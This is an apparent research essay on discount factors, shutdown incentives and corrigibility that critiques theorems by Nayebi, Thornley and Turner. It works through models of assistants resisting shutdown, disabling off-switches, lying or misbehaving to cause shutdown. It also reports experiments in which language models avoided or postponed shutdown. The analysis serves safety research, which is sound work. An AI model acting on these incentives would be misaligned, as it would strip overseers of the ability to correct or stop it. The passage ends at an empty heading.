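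The sum of the powers γ^(−t) enters the bound when we convert a limit on the discounted return into a limit on events. For γ = 0.99, the sum is about 171 at T = 100 and 2.3 million at T = 1,000. For γ = 0.9, it is about 340,000 at T = 100. The bound is proportional to the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds once T is well beyond the effective horizon.

Suppose C_Δ is 1, planning is perfect, γ is 0.99 and T is 100. The bound multiplies the model error by 400 and then by 171, so it guarantees a violation probability below 1% only if the model error is below 0.00000015. Even then the guarantee doesn't hold, because no choice of weights satisfies the theorem's conditions at γ = 0.99.

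### Why the theorem needs a very low discount factor

The requirement that every margin exceed ε_0 is difficult to meet. Nayebi notes that raising a safety weight increases the penalty for a violation in its own round, but also raises B_max and therefore the worst possible later loss. Adding 1 to α1 adds 2 to Δ1 and 2γ/(1 − γ) to ε_0, so it helps only if γ is below 1/2. Adding 1 to α4 adds at most 1 to Δ3, so it helps only if γ is below 1/3. Nayebi concludes that designers can meet all three conditions for γ below 1/3 at best, and recommends clipping rewards for higher values of γ.

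The limit is in fact lower, because the weights must keep their order. Nayebi does not derive this, but it follows directly from the paper's definitions. Let m be the smallest of the three margins.

- Since Δ3 is at least m and c is at most 1, α4 must be at least m.
- The order of the weights then makes α3 and α2 at least m as well.
- Since Δ1 is at least m, 2α1 must be at least m + 2α3 + α4, which is at least 4m. So α1 is at least 2m.

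B_max therefore exceeds 5m, and ε_0 exceeds 10m·γ/(1 − γ). For m to be larger than ε_0, γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/10, so γ must be below 1/11. The effective horizon is then less than 1.1 rounds. With the example weights above, B_max is 21 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be even smaller, below 1/43.

Such a low γ makes the other part of the bound very large. At γ = 1/11, the sum of γ^(−t) over ten rounds is 2.6 billion, and a lower γ makes it larger. To guarantee a probability of violation below 1%, ε_γ·C_Δ would have to be below four trillionths. The theorem guarantees perfect behaviour from an assistant that makes no errors, but if the assistant makes even tiny errors, it gives no useful limit beyond the first few rounds.

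Clipping utilities does not fix the argument. If a designer clips each round's total utility to lie between −M and M, the later loss is at most 2M·γ/(1 − γ). But the gain from replacing a bad move in one round is also at most 2M, so the proof still needs γ below 1/2. Clipping can also remove the incentive for honesty that it is supposed to protect. With the example weights, a low-impact round of waiting and telling the truth is worth between 11 and 13, and the same round with a lie is worth between 3 and 5. If the designer clips at 2, both are worth 2, so lying no longer reduces utility. Clipping only the task score does not change the limit of 1/11, since the derivation holds even when B is zero. Rescaling all utilities shrinks both the margins and ε_0.

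A patient assistant could actually misbehave under these utilities, so the low limit on γ is not just a weakness of the proof. Nayebi does not specify how the assistant scores after shutdown. Read literally, the definition gives deference a value of 0 in any round where the assistant makes none of its three moves, so an assistant that has been switched off stops earning α1.

Suppose the person would switch the assistant off now, but would approve everything from the next round on if the assistant were still running. Suppose also that the task score is 0 throughout and the weights are those in the example. Acting unasked lowers the score in the present round by at most 24 (16 for deference, 5 for switch access and 3 for impact). Staying on adds 8 for deference in every later round, a discounted total of 8γ/(1 − γ) if there is no horizon. This total exceeds 24 when γ is above 0.75, so the best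 policy is then to act without approval. Changing the weights cannot prevent this, because the present loss is always less than 4α1 and the later gain is α1·γ/(1 − γ), which makes acting unasked the better choice whenever γ is above 0.8.

The assistant in this example, which has no task to protect, resists shutdown to keep collecting utility for deference. A designer can remove this motive by giving a switched-off assistant the same deference score as one that waits.

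### Net benefit and gradual loss of control

The theorem also has a clause on whether the assistant benefits the human, which builds on *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if the human requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue has lower expected utility than stopping it. They prove that a system's expected utility for the human is not negative if the system always obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human is vigilant, and can be shut down without harm.

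These conditions are needed because obedience alone does not make an assistant useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, the assistant's plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth and obeys, so the plan goes ahead and the result is worse than shutdown.

Nayebi's multi-round clause compares the discounted task utility of the whole run with that of immediate shutdown. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a violation, and let B be the most that any round can yield. The clause guarantees a benefit only if g is at least B, so every violation-free round must have an expected task utility of exactly B. Even then, the permitted error is zero, so the clause covers no assistant that makes mistakes. Nayebi's February 2026 version, published in a workshop's proceedings, keeps the condition.

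The condition is so strict because the proof uses the lowest possible value for running the assistant and the highest possible value, B per round, for shutting it down. Comparing the two directly gives a more useful condition. Suppose that runs without a violation are worth an average of s more per round than immediate shutdown, and that runs with a violation are worth at most 2B less per round. The assistant is then beneficial overall if the probability of a violation is at most s/(s + 2B), which is 4.8% when s is a tenth of B.

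Human vigilance alone does not guarantee a positive s. Carey and Everitt warn that an obedient agent can make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human has no reason to switch it off. Their third condition rules this out by requiring shutdown to be harmless under the policy the agent follows. Nayebi's multi-round version requires only that shutdown be harmless in the state before the first round. An assistant that gradually took over a hospital's scheduling could meet that requirement and still become very harmful to turn off.

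A further clause covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi tracks with a meter that starts at 0 and reaches 1 at complete loss of control. The published version describes the meter as a mathematical device that the assistant doesn't observe as part of its environment or earn utility from. Each action adds its designer-assigned risk to the meter, plus random noise. If no violation occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)).

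This bound on the probability of losing control is too weak to be reassuring. The meter cannot go above 1, so the bound is lowest when the level is just below 1, where it is about e^(−1/(2T)). That is 0.61 for one round, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. The bound stays below 1, as Nayebi says, but even in this most favourable case it allows up to a 95% chance of losing control over ten rounds.

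The proof also assumes that no move raises the expected level of the meter by more than doing nothing would, but the theorem's list of violations does not ensure this. A human could approve an action that the designer had assigned some risk, and the meter would rise even though the assistant had waited, told the truth and kept its impact score at 0.

If the expected level never rises, a much stronger bound holds. For a quantity that cannot be negative, a standard inequality limits the probability of ever reaching λ to the starting level divided by λ. A meter that starts at 0.05 would then have at most a 5% chance of reaching 1, however many rounds there are. The inequality does not apply to Nayebi's meter as defined, because the noise can push the meter below 0. Adding a floor at 0 would not solve this, because the noise alone could then raise the expected level. The inequality would apply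 if there were less noise near the floor.

### How large the safety weights must be

The main theorem fails for patient assistants because its proof replaces each bad move with waiting but allows for the possibility that the assistant then lies and acts unasked for the rest of the run. A better comparison also has the assistant behave safely in every later round. This repair and its numbers again follow from the paper's definitions, with the added assumption that an assistant that has been switched off keeps its full deference and truthfulness scores.

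The repair assumes that a safe move is available in every round, whatever has happened before. This is plausible here because the assistant can always say nothing and ask for approval to do nothing. Doing so earns it the highest possible safety utility, α1 + α3, in every round from t onwards. The original policy cannot earn more from the safety scores, so its only possible advantage is on the task, where it can gain at most 2Bα5 per round. Over all rounds from t onwards, the advantage is at most 2Bα5/(1 − γ).

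A violation therefore never pays if its cost in safety utility exceeds this amount. Acting unasked costs at least 2α1, a lie costs 2α3, and the mildest high-impact step costs c·α4. With c = 1, it is enough for α4, the smallest safety weight, to exceed

2Bα5/(1 − γ).

If Bα5 is 1, a safety weight above 200 is enough at γ = 0.99, and one above 2,000 is enough at γ = 0.999. With a finite horizon, the total weight of the T rounds replaces 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 1 that total is T, so the smallest safety weight must exceed 2Bα5·T. The repaired argument works for any γ below 1, and for γ = 1 if T is finite.

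In an early version of the paper, Nayebi suggests schemes that widen the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1. This cannot work under the original proof, because larger weights also make the worst possible future worse. It works after the repair, because the safety weights no longer affect how much can be gained or lost later.

The required weights can be much larger if c is small. If the mildest possible impact penalty is 0.01, α4 must be a hundred times as large, or 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Nayebi's published version remedies this by rounding every impact penalty up to a multiple of some fixed step. Even a trivial side effect then receives a penalty of at least one full step, so an assistant may avoid useful actions that have one.

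The repair also depends on B, the assumed maximum task score. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticises an earlier proposal to penalise blocking shutdown, because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The same objection applies to the weighted sum if the task score has no upper limit or the designer has set B too low. For example, if a rare opportunity is worth ten times B in every round, the safety weights also have to be ten times larger.

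A subtler problem is that the assistant may not know whether a move is a violation. It knows whether it is waiting, but the truth of a message can depend on facts it has not observed. If a statement has a probability p of being false, the expected penalty for making it is 2α3·p, while staying silent could lose up to 2Bα5/(1 − γ) in task utility. Suppose γ = 0.99, Bα5 = 1 and α3 = 400, which is twice the required minimum. When silence would lose the maximum task utility of 200, the best policy is to make any statement with less than a 25% chance of being false. Lowering that threshold to 1% would require an α3 of 10,000.

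Nayebi's proof avoids this problem by replacing false sentences with true ones, which assumes the assistant can always tell them apart. If the weights are finite, how large they must be depends on γ, T and how much risk people will accept. If safety had strict priority instead, no task gain could justify even a small risk.

The guarantee also covers only the assistant's own moves. Agents that the assistant creates inherit its utilities, but each may have its own errors. If an assistant creates 99 agents and each of the 100, including the assistant, has a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation can be close to 10%.

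### Why late rounds still weaken the bound

The repaired proof can also avoid adding up the rounds one by one. Let the assistant follow its usual policy until it is about to act unasked for the first time, and have it behave safely from then on. If this happens in round t, the return improves by at least γ^t·D, where D is 2α1 minus the most that the task could gain. The latest possible round is T − 1, so the improvement is at least γ^(T−1)·D whenever the assistant would have acted unasked at all. If the control error is measured with the learned utility, the probability that the assistant ever acts unasked is at most

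[control error·γ^(−(T−1)) + 2·(model error)·(1 + γ^(−1) + … + γ^(−(T−1)))]/D.

The same reasoning covers lies and high-impact steps that the assistant can recognise in advance. For planning mistakes, a single power of γ replaces Nayebi's sum, which reduces the factor from 171 to 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and T = 100. The full sum remains for the model error.

| γ | T | Smallest safety weight must exceed (as a multiple of Bα5) | Factor on the control error | Factor on twice the model error |
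|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 127 | 2.7 | 171 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 200 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,265 | 2.7 | 1,718 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A lower γ allows smaller safety weights, because less task utility is at stake later. But for a given number of rounds, a lower γ also makes both error factors larger. A better proof could not remove the powers of γ from the factor on the control error, because an assistant can have a tiny control error and still be certain to commit a violation in a late round.

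For example, let γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and Bα5 = 1, with all four safety weights at about 400. Suppose the assistant behaves perfectly for 999 rounds and is certain to act unasked in the last one. The violation reduces that round's reward by 800, but the discount multiplies this loss by 0.000044, to about 0.035. The assistant's lifetime failure probability is 100%, yet its return falls short of the best achievable, about 80,000, by less than one part in two million.

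At γ = 1, the safety weights would have to be about ten times larger to keep the same safety factor. The same violation would then lower the return by about 8,000 out of 8 million, or one part in a thousand. An evaluation that compared returns would be far more likely to detect it.

Discounting makes the effect of model error worse, contrary to the main argument for discounting. Errors add up more slowly in a discounted return, but the loss from a late violation shrinks faster. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, discounting reduces the total weight on the per-round errors from 100 to 63, and it reduces the loss from a violation in the last round to 37% of its full value. Dividing 63 by 0.37 gives 171, which is worse than the 100 without discounting.

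Raising the safety weights further does not solve this if the assistant has to learn its scores. An error of δ in the deference score changes the round's utility by α1·δ, so the model error grows in proportion to α1. D also grows with α1 but is always less than 2α1. With a model error of α1·δ, the bound is therefore at least δ times the sum of the γ^(−t), whatever the weights. To get the bound below 1% at γ = 0.99, δ has to be below 0.00006 for 100 rounds and below 0.000000005 for 1,000. Without discounting, the limits on δ are 0.0001 and 0.00001.

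A designer could cancel the discount factor by making the safety weights grow as γ^(−t), so that a violation carried the same penalty in every round. The assistant would then discount its task scores but not its safety scores.

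## The case for impatience: short-sighted agents gain less by resisting shutdown

A patient assistant needs large safety weights because it would lose a lot of future task utility if it were shut down. A developer could instead make the assistant care less about the future, so that it has little reason to keep itself running. This argument for a low γ or a short T applies even to an assistant that predicts and plans perfectly, because it does not depend on errors adding up.

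### What staying on is worth

Suppose an assistant earns r per round, and people will switch it off before the next round unless it does something now to stop them. If it stops them, it gains the utility of rounds 1 to T − 1, which is worth

r·(γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = r·(γ − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

An assistant that expects a reward of r at every later step will give up anything less than the discounted sum of those rewards to avoid shutdown. With no finite horizon, this limit is r at a discount factor of γ = 0.5, 9r at γ = 0.9 and 99r at γ = 0.99. A short horizon also lowers the limit. With a horizon of T = 10 steps, it is about 8.6r at γ = 0.99 and 9r without discounting.

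The limit on what the assistant would give up to stay on reaches zero only if γ = 0 or T = 1. At γ = 0.5, it would still give up a whole round's work, and a software agent may be able to disable a shutdown script with a single command. Impatience therefore protects people only if the off-switch takes a lot of work to defeat. The limit also depends on what the assistant would earn after resisting. If escaping human control would let it earn 100r per round, it would give up as much as 100r even at γ = 0.5.

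People do not usually announce a shutdown one round ahead. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes a constant probability p of shutdown in each round. An agent that accepts this risk expects r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because the risk in effect lowers its discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). An agent that removes the risk forgoes one round's reward, loses a further C, and then earns r in every later round. Those later rewards are worth γr/(1 − γ). The amount by which they exceed the value of accepting the risk is the highest C the agent would accept.

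Saklakov assumes that resistance always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the agent would also need a high enough chance of success. The last column of this table shows the chance it would need if it gave up only the round's work to make the attempt.

| γ | Risk of shutdown per round | Highest cost the agent would pay, in rounds of work | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
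| 0.5 | 50% | none | never worth trying |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.8 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 908 | 9% |

A very patient agent would thus try to remove even a small risk of shutdown when its chance of success is low. If resisting is certain to succeed and the agent gives up only that round's work, it gains by resisting whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), where p is the risk of shutdown. This is a simpler form of Saklakov's threshold. The threshold is 0.91 for a 1% risk and 0.99 for a risk of one in 10,000. If γ is below 0.5, the agent doesn't gain by resisting under these conditions, however high the risk.

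### Thornley's theorem on patience

These calculations assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general result, the Third Theorem, which needs only a few conditions on an agent's preferences. It describes each possible history as a list of utilities, one per round, that ends in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. The theorem has four conditions:

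- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- The agent is indifferent between two histories if they have the same utility in every round and the button press comes in the same round.
- For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Thornley calls this Completeness.
- The agent's preferences are transitive, so if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.

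Thornley defines patience by the trades an agent makes between an earlier and a later round. A patient agent gives up an amount e in the earlier round to gain k·e in the later one. It also refuses to gain e in the earlier round if it would then lose l·e in the later one. The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be. For an agent that discounts by γ per round, both must exceed γ^(−n) when the rounds are n apart. With γ = 0.9 and n = 10, this threshold is about 2.9.

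The proof compares a history in which the agent keeps running with one that is identical until someone presses the button:

1. By Completeness, the agent prefers the longer history, prefers the shorter one or is indifferent.
2. Suppose it prefers the longer one. Because it is patient, it likes the longer history even better with e less early on and k·e more later. By transitivity, it prefers this version to the shorter history, so it accepts an early loss in a history where it stays on.
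3. Suppose it prefers the shorter one. Because it is patient, it likes the longer history less with e more early on and l·e less later. By transitivity, it prefers the shorter history to this version, so it gives up an early gain in order to be shut down.
4. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

The theorem therefore covers agents that try to cause shutdown as well as agents that try to prevent it. At γ = 0.9, an assistant that loses 1 point per round to complaints, and scores 0 once it is off, would sacrifice up to 9 points to be switched off. It might, for example, misbehave on purpose. Corrigibility rules out this behaviour too, and a lower γ weakens the incentives both to cause shutdown and to prevent it.

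Thornley's example is an agent whose utility is the number of facts it discovers. To be useful at all, it should prefer finding no facts now and 101 in the next round to finding 50 now and none in the next round. Suppose it also doesn't care whether shutdown comes immediately after the 50 facts or after one further round with no facts. Then it must prefer finding no facts now and 101 in the next round to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent that discounts by γ has this preference whenever 101γ is greater than 50, so a γ of 0.5 is enough.

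The proof does not show that the agent would give up e for survival alone, because in step 2 the agent also gains k·e. The theorem also covers rankings of histories rather than actions, and Thornley concludes only that it "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on the button.

One response is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that developers could verify that such an aversion was general enough or strong enough, and notes that a patient agent has more reason to look for methods that its training did not cover. A more patient agent also needs a stronger aversion. An aversion equivalent to losing 20 rounds of work is enough at γ = 0.95, where staying on is worth 19 rounds, but far too weak at γ = 0.99. Thornley therefore considers training impatient agents with a discounted reward, and calls the idea promising if people can ensure that interfering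 would actually require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Shutdown could also serve an agent's goal well. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how common such goals are. It takes a reward function, which assigns a utility to every state of the world, and shuffles which state gets which utility. An action counts as tending to be optimal if it is best for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is.

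"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its shutdown result for agents that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up for good. Shutdown is a single final state, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in any of several. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states makes staying on best. Because there are several states to swap with, most ways of rearranging the rewards favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

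In a small example, shutdown is best for fewer reward functions as the discount factor γ rises. An agent can shut down, or it can spend one round in a corridor and then stay in one of nine rooms. Each of these 11 states has a utility drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's utility in every round, as in Turner and colleagues' model. Shutdown is best if its utility exceeds (1 − γ) times the corridor's plus γ times the best room's. The corridor's utility averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9, so shutdown is best for a share of 0.5 − 0.4γ of the reward functions. A myopic agent (γ = 0) compares shutdown only with the corridor, so it prefers shutdown half the time. The share is 30% at γ = 0.5 and 14% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 10% as γ approaches 1.

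Turner and colleagues prove less about values of γ just below 1. Their measure of power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1. But they only conjecture that optimal agents with such a γ would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Another of their theorems holds for every γ, so a low γ does not rule out power-seeking. However, that theorem requires one action to leave open a full copy of the options that the other leaves open, and few environments are so symmetrical. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted policies may gather short-term power, while those with γ near 1 may gather long-term power.

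Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to agents that have learned a goal in training. They assume the goal is chosen at random from all those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. The agent then meets a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never saw in training, and it can either shut down or carry on. In this model the shutdown state gives reward only once, while the agent can return to some other states repeatedly.

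If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the utilities it assigns to the shutdown state and to a state the agent can revisit gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The new goal favours staying on if the discounted number of visits to that state is greater than 1. If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour staying on, or at least 90% for nine such states.

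How high γ has to be depends on how far away these states are. If the agent arrives d rounds from now and then stays, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for every γ above 0 if d = 1, above 0.5 if d = 2, above about 0.84 if d = 11, and above about 0.97 if d = 101. Lowering γ therefore removes the incentive to reach distant states but not nearby ones, so "close enough to 1" can be a fairly low number if the agent has something rewarding to do right away.

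### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these theorems do not show that a dangerous agent would be hard to shut down. Thorstad first objects that an earlier theorem in Thornley's paper leaves out what happens once someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice in the same way, because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous and because an agent that cares about human wishes will give weight to the request itself.

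The first reason is that, by the logic of the off-switch game, a patient agent needs a more convincing warning before it accepts shutdown. Suppose an assistant expects to earn 1 per round indefinitely, and takes a shutdown request to mean that continuing might cause an immediate loss of 1,000 and end its work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it stops if it thinks the loss is more than 0.9% likely, but this threshold rises to 9% at γ = 0.99. An agent that trusts its own judgement more than the human's may not find any warning convincing.

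The second reason applies only after someone has made the request. A dog that drops food on command but still wants to eat it has a reason to eat out of earshot. Similarly, an assistant that dislikes disobeying orders may try to prevent the order, for instance by hiding a problem. Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem requires that agents not prevent such requests, so the second reason does not fully solve it.

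The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when shutdown was given priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that clear, well-explained requests mostly work, and that none of these tests involved serious harm.

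*ShutdownMod* (2026) examined the reasons agents gave for not stopping. The agents said they doubted that the request was genuine, put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. In one run, the model Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but still put it off because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". The reasons a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour. But if they are accurate, lowering γ would do little to reduce this kind of resistance. Submitting finished work takes one more round, and if it is worth 20, an agent with γ = 0.5 would still accept an immediate loss of up to 10 to do it.

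Thorstad's second objection is to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with the training are equally likely. If that were true, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. Real models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), and Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among their simplifications. A weaker version of their argument still holds. Suppose training makes a goal that accepts shutdown w times as likely as each of the n swapped versions that reject it. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is then w/(w + n). For acceptance to be 99% likely, w must be 891 with nine swapped versions and 99 with one. Lowering γ reduces n, and so reduces the w that training must achieve. Thorstad also accepts that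 current training may include too few shutdown requests.

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Similarly, the theorems show that staying on is useful for many goals, but not that an agent would sacrifice everything else for it. If agents have competing concerns, the incentive that impatience removes is less dangerous, and developers have less reason to accept the drawbacks of impatience.

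### Myopic agents and agents with a deadline

The most direct proposal is to build a strictly myopic agent, with γ = 0. It would give up no immediate reward to avoid a shutdown in the next round, because it gives future rewards no weight. To make such an agent useful, a person can score each move by how good its long-term results are likely to be. The person then looks ahead, while the agent only tries to earn a high score now. MONA, a training method for language models, applies this idea.

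A myopic agent's immediate goal can still be unsafe. An agent that wants approval in the current round may mislead the person who gives it. A myopic agent can even want, in every round, to keep its off-switch from working.

A myopic agent (γ = 0) may also act as if it cared about later rounds, depending on how it reasons about copies of itself. Suppose pressing a button gains the agent 1 unit of utility now and loses it 10 in the next round. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent believes that the same reasoning led it to the same decision in the previous round, it could treat pressing as a sign that it has already lost 10. It may then decide not to press, giving up 1 now and sparing the next round the loss of 10.

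A second proposal is to make the agent's utility depend only on what happens up to a fixed date. For example, a trading agent might care only about an account's balance at midnight. Without discounting, an agent with n rounds left will sacrifice up to (n − 1)·r to avoid shutdown. With a deadline 100 rounds away, that is 99r at the start, 9r when ten rounds remain, and nothing in the last round. The deadline must stay fixed for this to work, because an agent that always looks 100 rounds ahead would sacrifice up to 99r in every round.

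An objective that ends on a set date doesn't limit how much an agent can do before then. An agent that can run faster or copy itself can fit in far more work, and a very capable one could do great damage in a day. An agent may also try to change the clock that its objective uses. If the owner starts a new copy every morning, the copies could pursue a plan that lasts for months, provided each has some reason to help the next. The objective also doesn't discourage harm that occurs after the date.

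### The cost in usefulness

Thornley argues that an agent's level of patience limits how useful it can be. An agent that ignores everything after the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly", because useful work usually takes many steps.

Suppose an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards can give up c now for a project that yields v in every later round. With no horizon, it does so if c is less than vγ/(1 − γ). The formula for resisting shutdown is the same, with r in place of v, because resisting is in effect an investment that yields the agent's future work. A discount factor that makes a useful project worthwhile therefore also makes resisting shutdown worthwhile if the ratio of c to yield is the same.

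The tool-building assistant from the first section, which earns 1 per round without its tool and 1.25 with it, builds the tool only if γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.8, it would give up as much as 4 to avoid shutdown before it has the tool, and 5 afterwards. A lower γ would reduce these amounts, but the assistant would then not build the tool.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which a planner with limited foresight earns nothing. The task lasts H rounds and consists of a series of forks. At each fork, neither path gives any reward for k rounds, and then the good path gives R while the decoy gives nothing. A planner that looks only k rounds ahead cannot tell the paths apart, so it chooses by a superficial score that favours the decoy. The best policy earns R at every fork, and the number of forks is (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down. With H = 101 and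 R = 1, the best policy earns 20 when k = 4 and 10 when k = 9.

The result is a worst case, because a planner that broke ties at random would earn half of the maximum on average. It also applies to a strict cut-off, not to discounting. An agent with any γ above 0 gives some weight to the delayed reward, so it would take the good path at every fork. The decoy can mislead this agent only by offering an immediate reward, and the size needed shrinks quickly as γ falls. With k = 10, an immediate reward of 0.1% of R is enough at γ = 0.5, but just over 90% is needed at γ = 0.99.

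Wang and colleagues also tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that required following a chain of links through a database. When it chose each link by its immediate appeal, its accuracy fell quickly as the chains got longer. Simulating the later steps before each choice slowed the decline. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods did about equally well, so much of the lost accuracy came from a short-sighted first step.

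A myopic agent can avoid such traps if a person scores each move by its likely long-term results. Its usefulness is then limited by the person's foresight. This may be acceptable for drafting emails, but it is a serious restriction when people use the agent because it plans better than they do.

### The cost in deterrence

Impatience also makes an agent harder to deter. Suppose an agent can gain g once by misbehaving, after which people reduce its utility by ℓ in every later round. With no horizon, the punishment costs it ℓγ/(1 − γ). The agent behaves if this is at least g, which means

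γ ≥ g/(g + ℓ).

If the gain is ten times the punishment per round, γ must be at least 0.91 for the punishment to deter the agent. If people notice only one violation in ten, the expected punishment is a tenth as large and γ must be at least 0.99. A myopic agent takes any gain, since all of the punishment comes later. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) presents an economic model of an employer who monitors a possibly dishonest agent. The model has a related effect, in which a more patient dishonest agent discounts its eventual firing less.

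If the punishment is shutdown, ℓ equals r, and the threat deters any violation that gains the agent less than rγ/(1 − γ). This is also the most that the agent would give up to disable the off-switch. At γ = 0.9, the threat deters violations that gain less than 9r, but the agent would give up as much as 9r to disable the switch. At γ = 0.1, both figures fall to about 0.11r, so the agent has little reason to disable the switch, but the threat of shutdown also deters little. An impatient agent therefore suits developers who can block violations directly, while a patient one suits those who rely on punishing violations afterwards and can protect the switch.

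A known last round weakens deterrence further, because no punishment can follow it. If people are certain to impose the penalty, only the final rounds are at risk. With g = 10, ℓ = 1 and no discounting, the agent misbehaves once ten or fewer rounds remain. If the only punishment is a loss of trust, the problem can spread to earlier rounds. Both sides know that the agent will misbehave in the last round, so people will not trust it then, whatever it has done before. The agent therefore has no trust to lose by misbehaving in the second-to-last round, so people will not trust it in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

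An uncertain ending prevents this. If the work has a 5% chance of ending after each round, an agent that does not discount has the same incentives as one with γ = 0.95, which is patient enough for the penalty in this example to deter it in every round. But if people could also switch the agent off before the work ended, it would give up as many as 19 rounds of work to stop them.

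## The case against discounting: late violations cost almost nothing

Punishment deters an impatient agent poorly because it comes later. The harm an agent causes often comes later too, and a discounted objective shrinks it by the same factor. Critics of discounting therefore consider the discounted sum the wrong tool for safety. A safety property applies equally to every round, so an assistant that disables its off-switch in round 5,000 violates it as completely as one that does so in round 5. In a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, the violation in round 5 keeps about 95% of its weight, and the one in round 5,000 keeps about 10^(−22) of it.

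### What a discounted limit on violations guarantees

Safe reinforcement learning often adds a limit on failures to the objective. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, for example, require the discounted average of the agent's survival probabilities to be at least 1 − δ. Apart from a shift of one round, this is the same as requiring

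p_0 + γ·p_1 + γ²·p_2 + … ≤ δ,

where p_t is the probability that the first violation happens in round t. The left-hand side is the discounted failure probability. No term in it is negative, so each term is at most δ, which gives

p_t ≤ δ·γ^(−t).

The factor γ^(−t) also weakens Nayebi's bound. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the limit on p_t is 0.27% at round 100 and 15% at round 500, and it passes 100% after round 687, so it rules out nothing from then on. An assistant that behaves perfectly through round 687 and is certain to commit a violation in round 688 meets the requirement. To keep the chance of a violation within 1,000 rounds below 1%, a developer would need a δ below 0.00000044. No positive δ limits that chance over an unlimited number of rounds.

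Wagener and colleagues prove that their method yields a policy whose discounted failure probability is at most ε higher than that of a given backup policy, where ε is the error left over from training. Even if the backup policy never fails, with an ε of 0.001 the guarantee allows a policy that is certain to fail in round 688.

A small risk that never goes away is a more realistic case. Suppose an assistant has a risk h of 1 in 10,000 of committing a violation in each round. Its discounted failure probability is

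h/(1 − γ(1 − h)),

or 0.99% at γ = 0.99. Yet it has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 rounds and a 99.995% chance within 100,000, and it is certain to fail in the end. Compare an assistant that has a 1% risk in its first round and none afterwards. Its lifetime failure probability is 1%, but its discounted failure probability is also 1%, slightly higher than that of the assistant that is certain to fail. A developer who picked the lower discounted figure would pick the wrong assistant.

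A nearly perfect return does not rule out permanent disobedience either. Suppose obedience earns 1 per round and disobedience earns −1, so the best return at γ = 0.99 is 100. Disobeying in every round from round n onwards reduces the return by 2γ^n/(1 − γ) = 200·γ^n, which is less than 0.01 once n reaches 986. An assistant can therefore obey up to round 985, disobey forever after, and still achieve a return of more than 99.99. Its long-run average utility is −1, the worst possible. Halving the permitted shortfall from the best return delays the start of permanent disobedience by only 69 rounds. Even with a permitted shortfall of one billionth, the assistant could disobey from round 2,590 on.

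### How discounting changes choices

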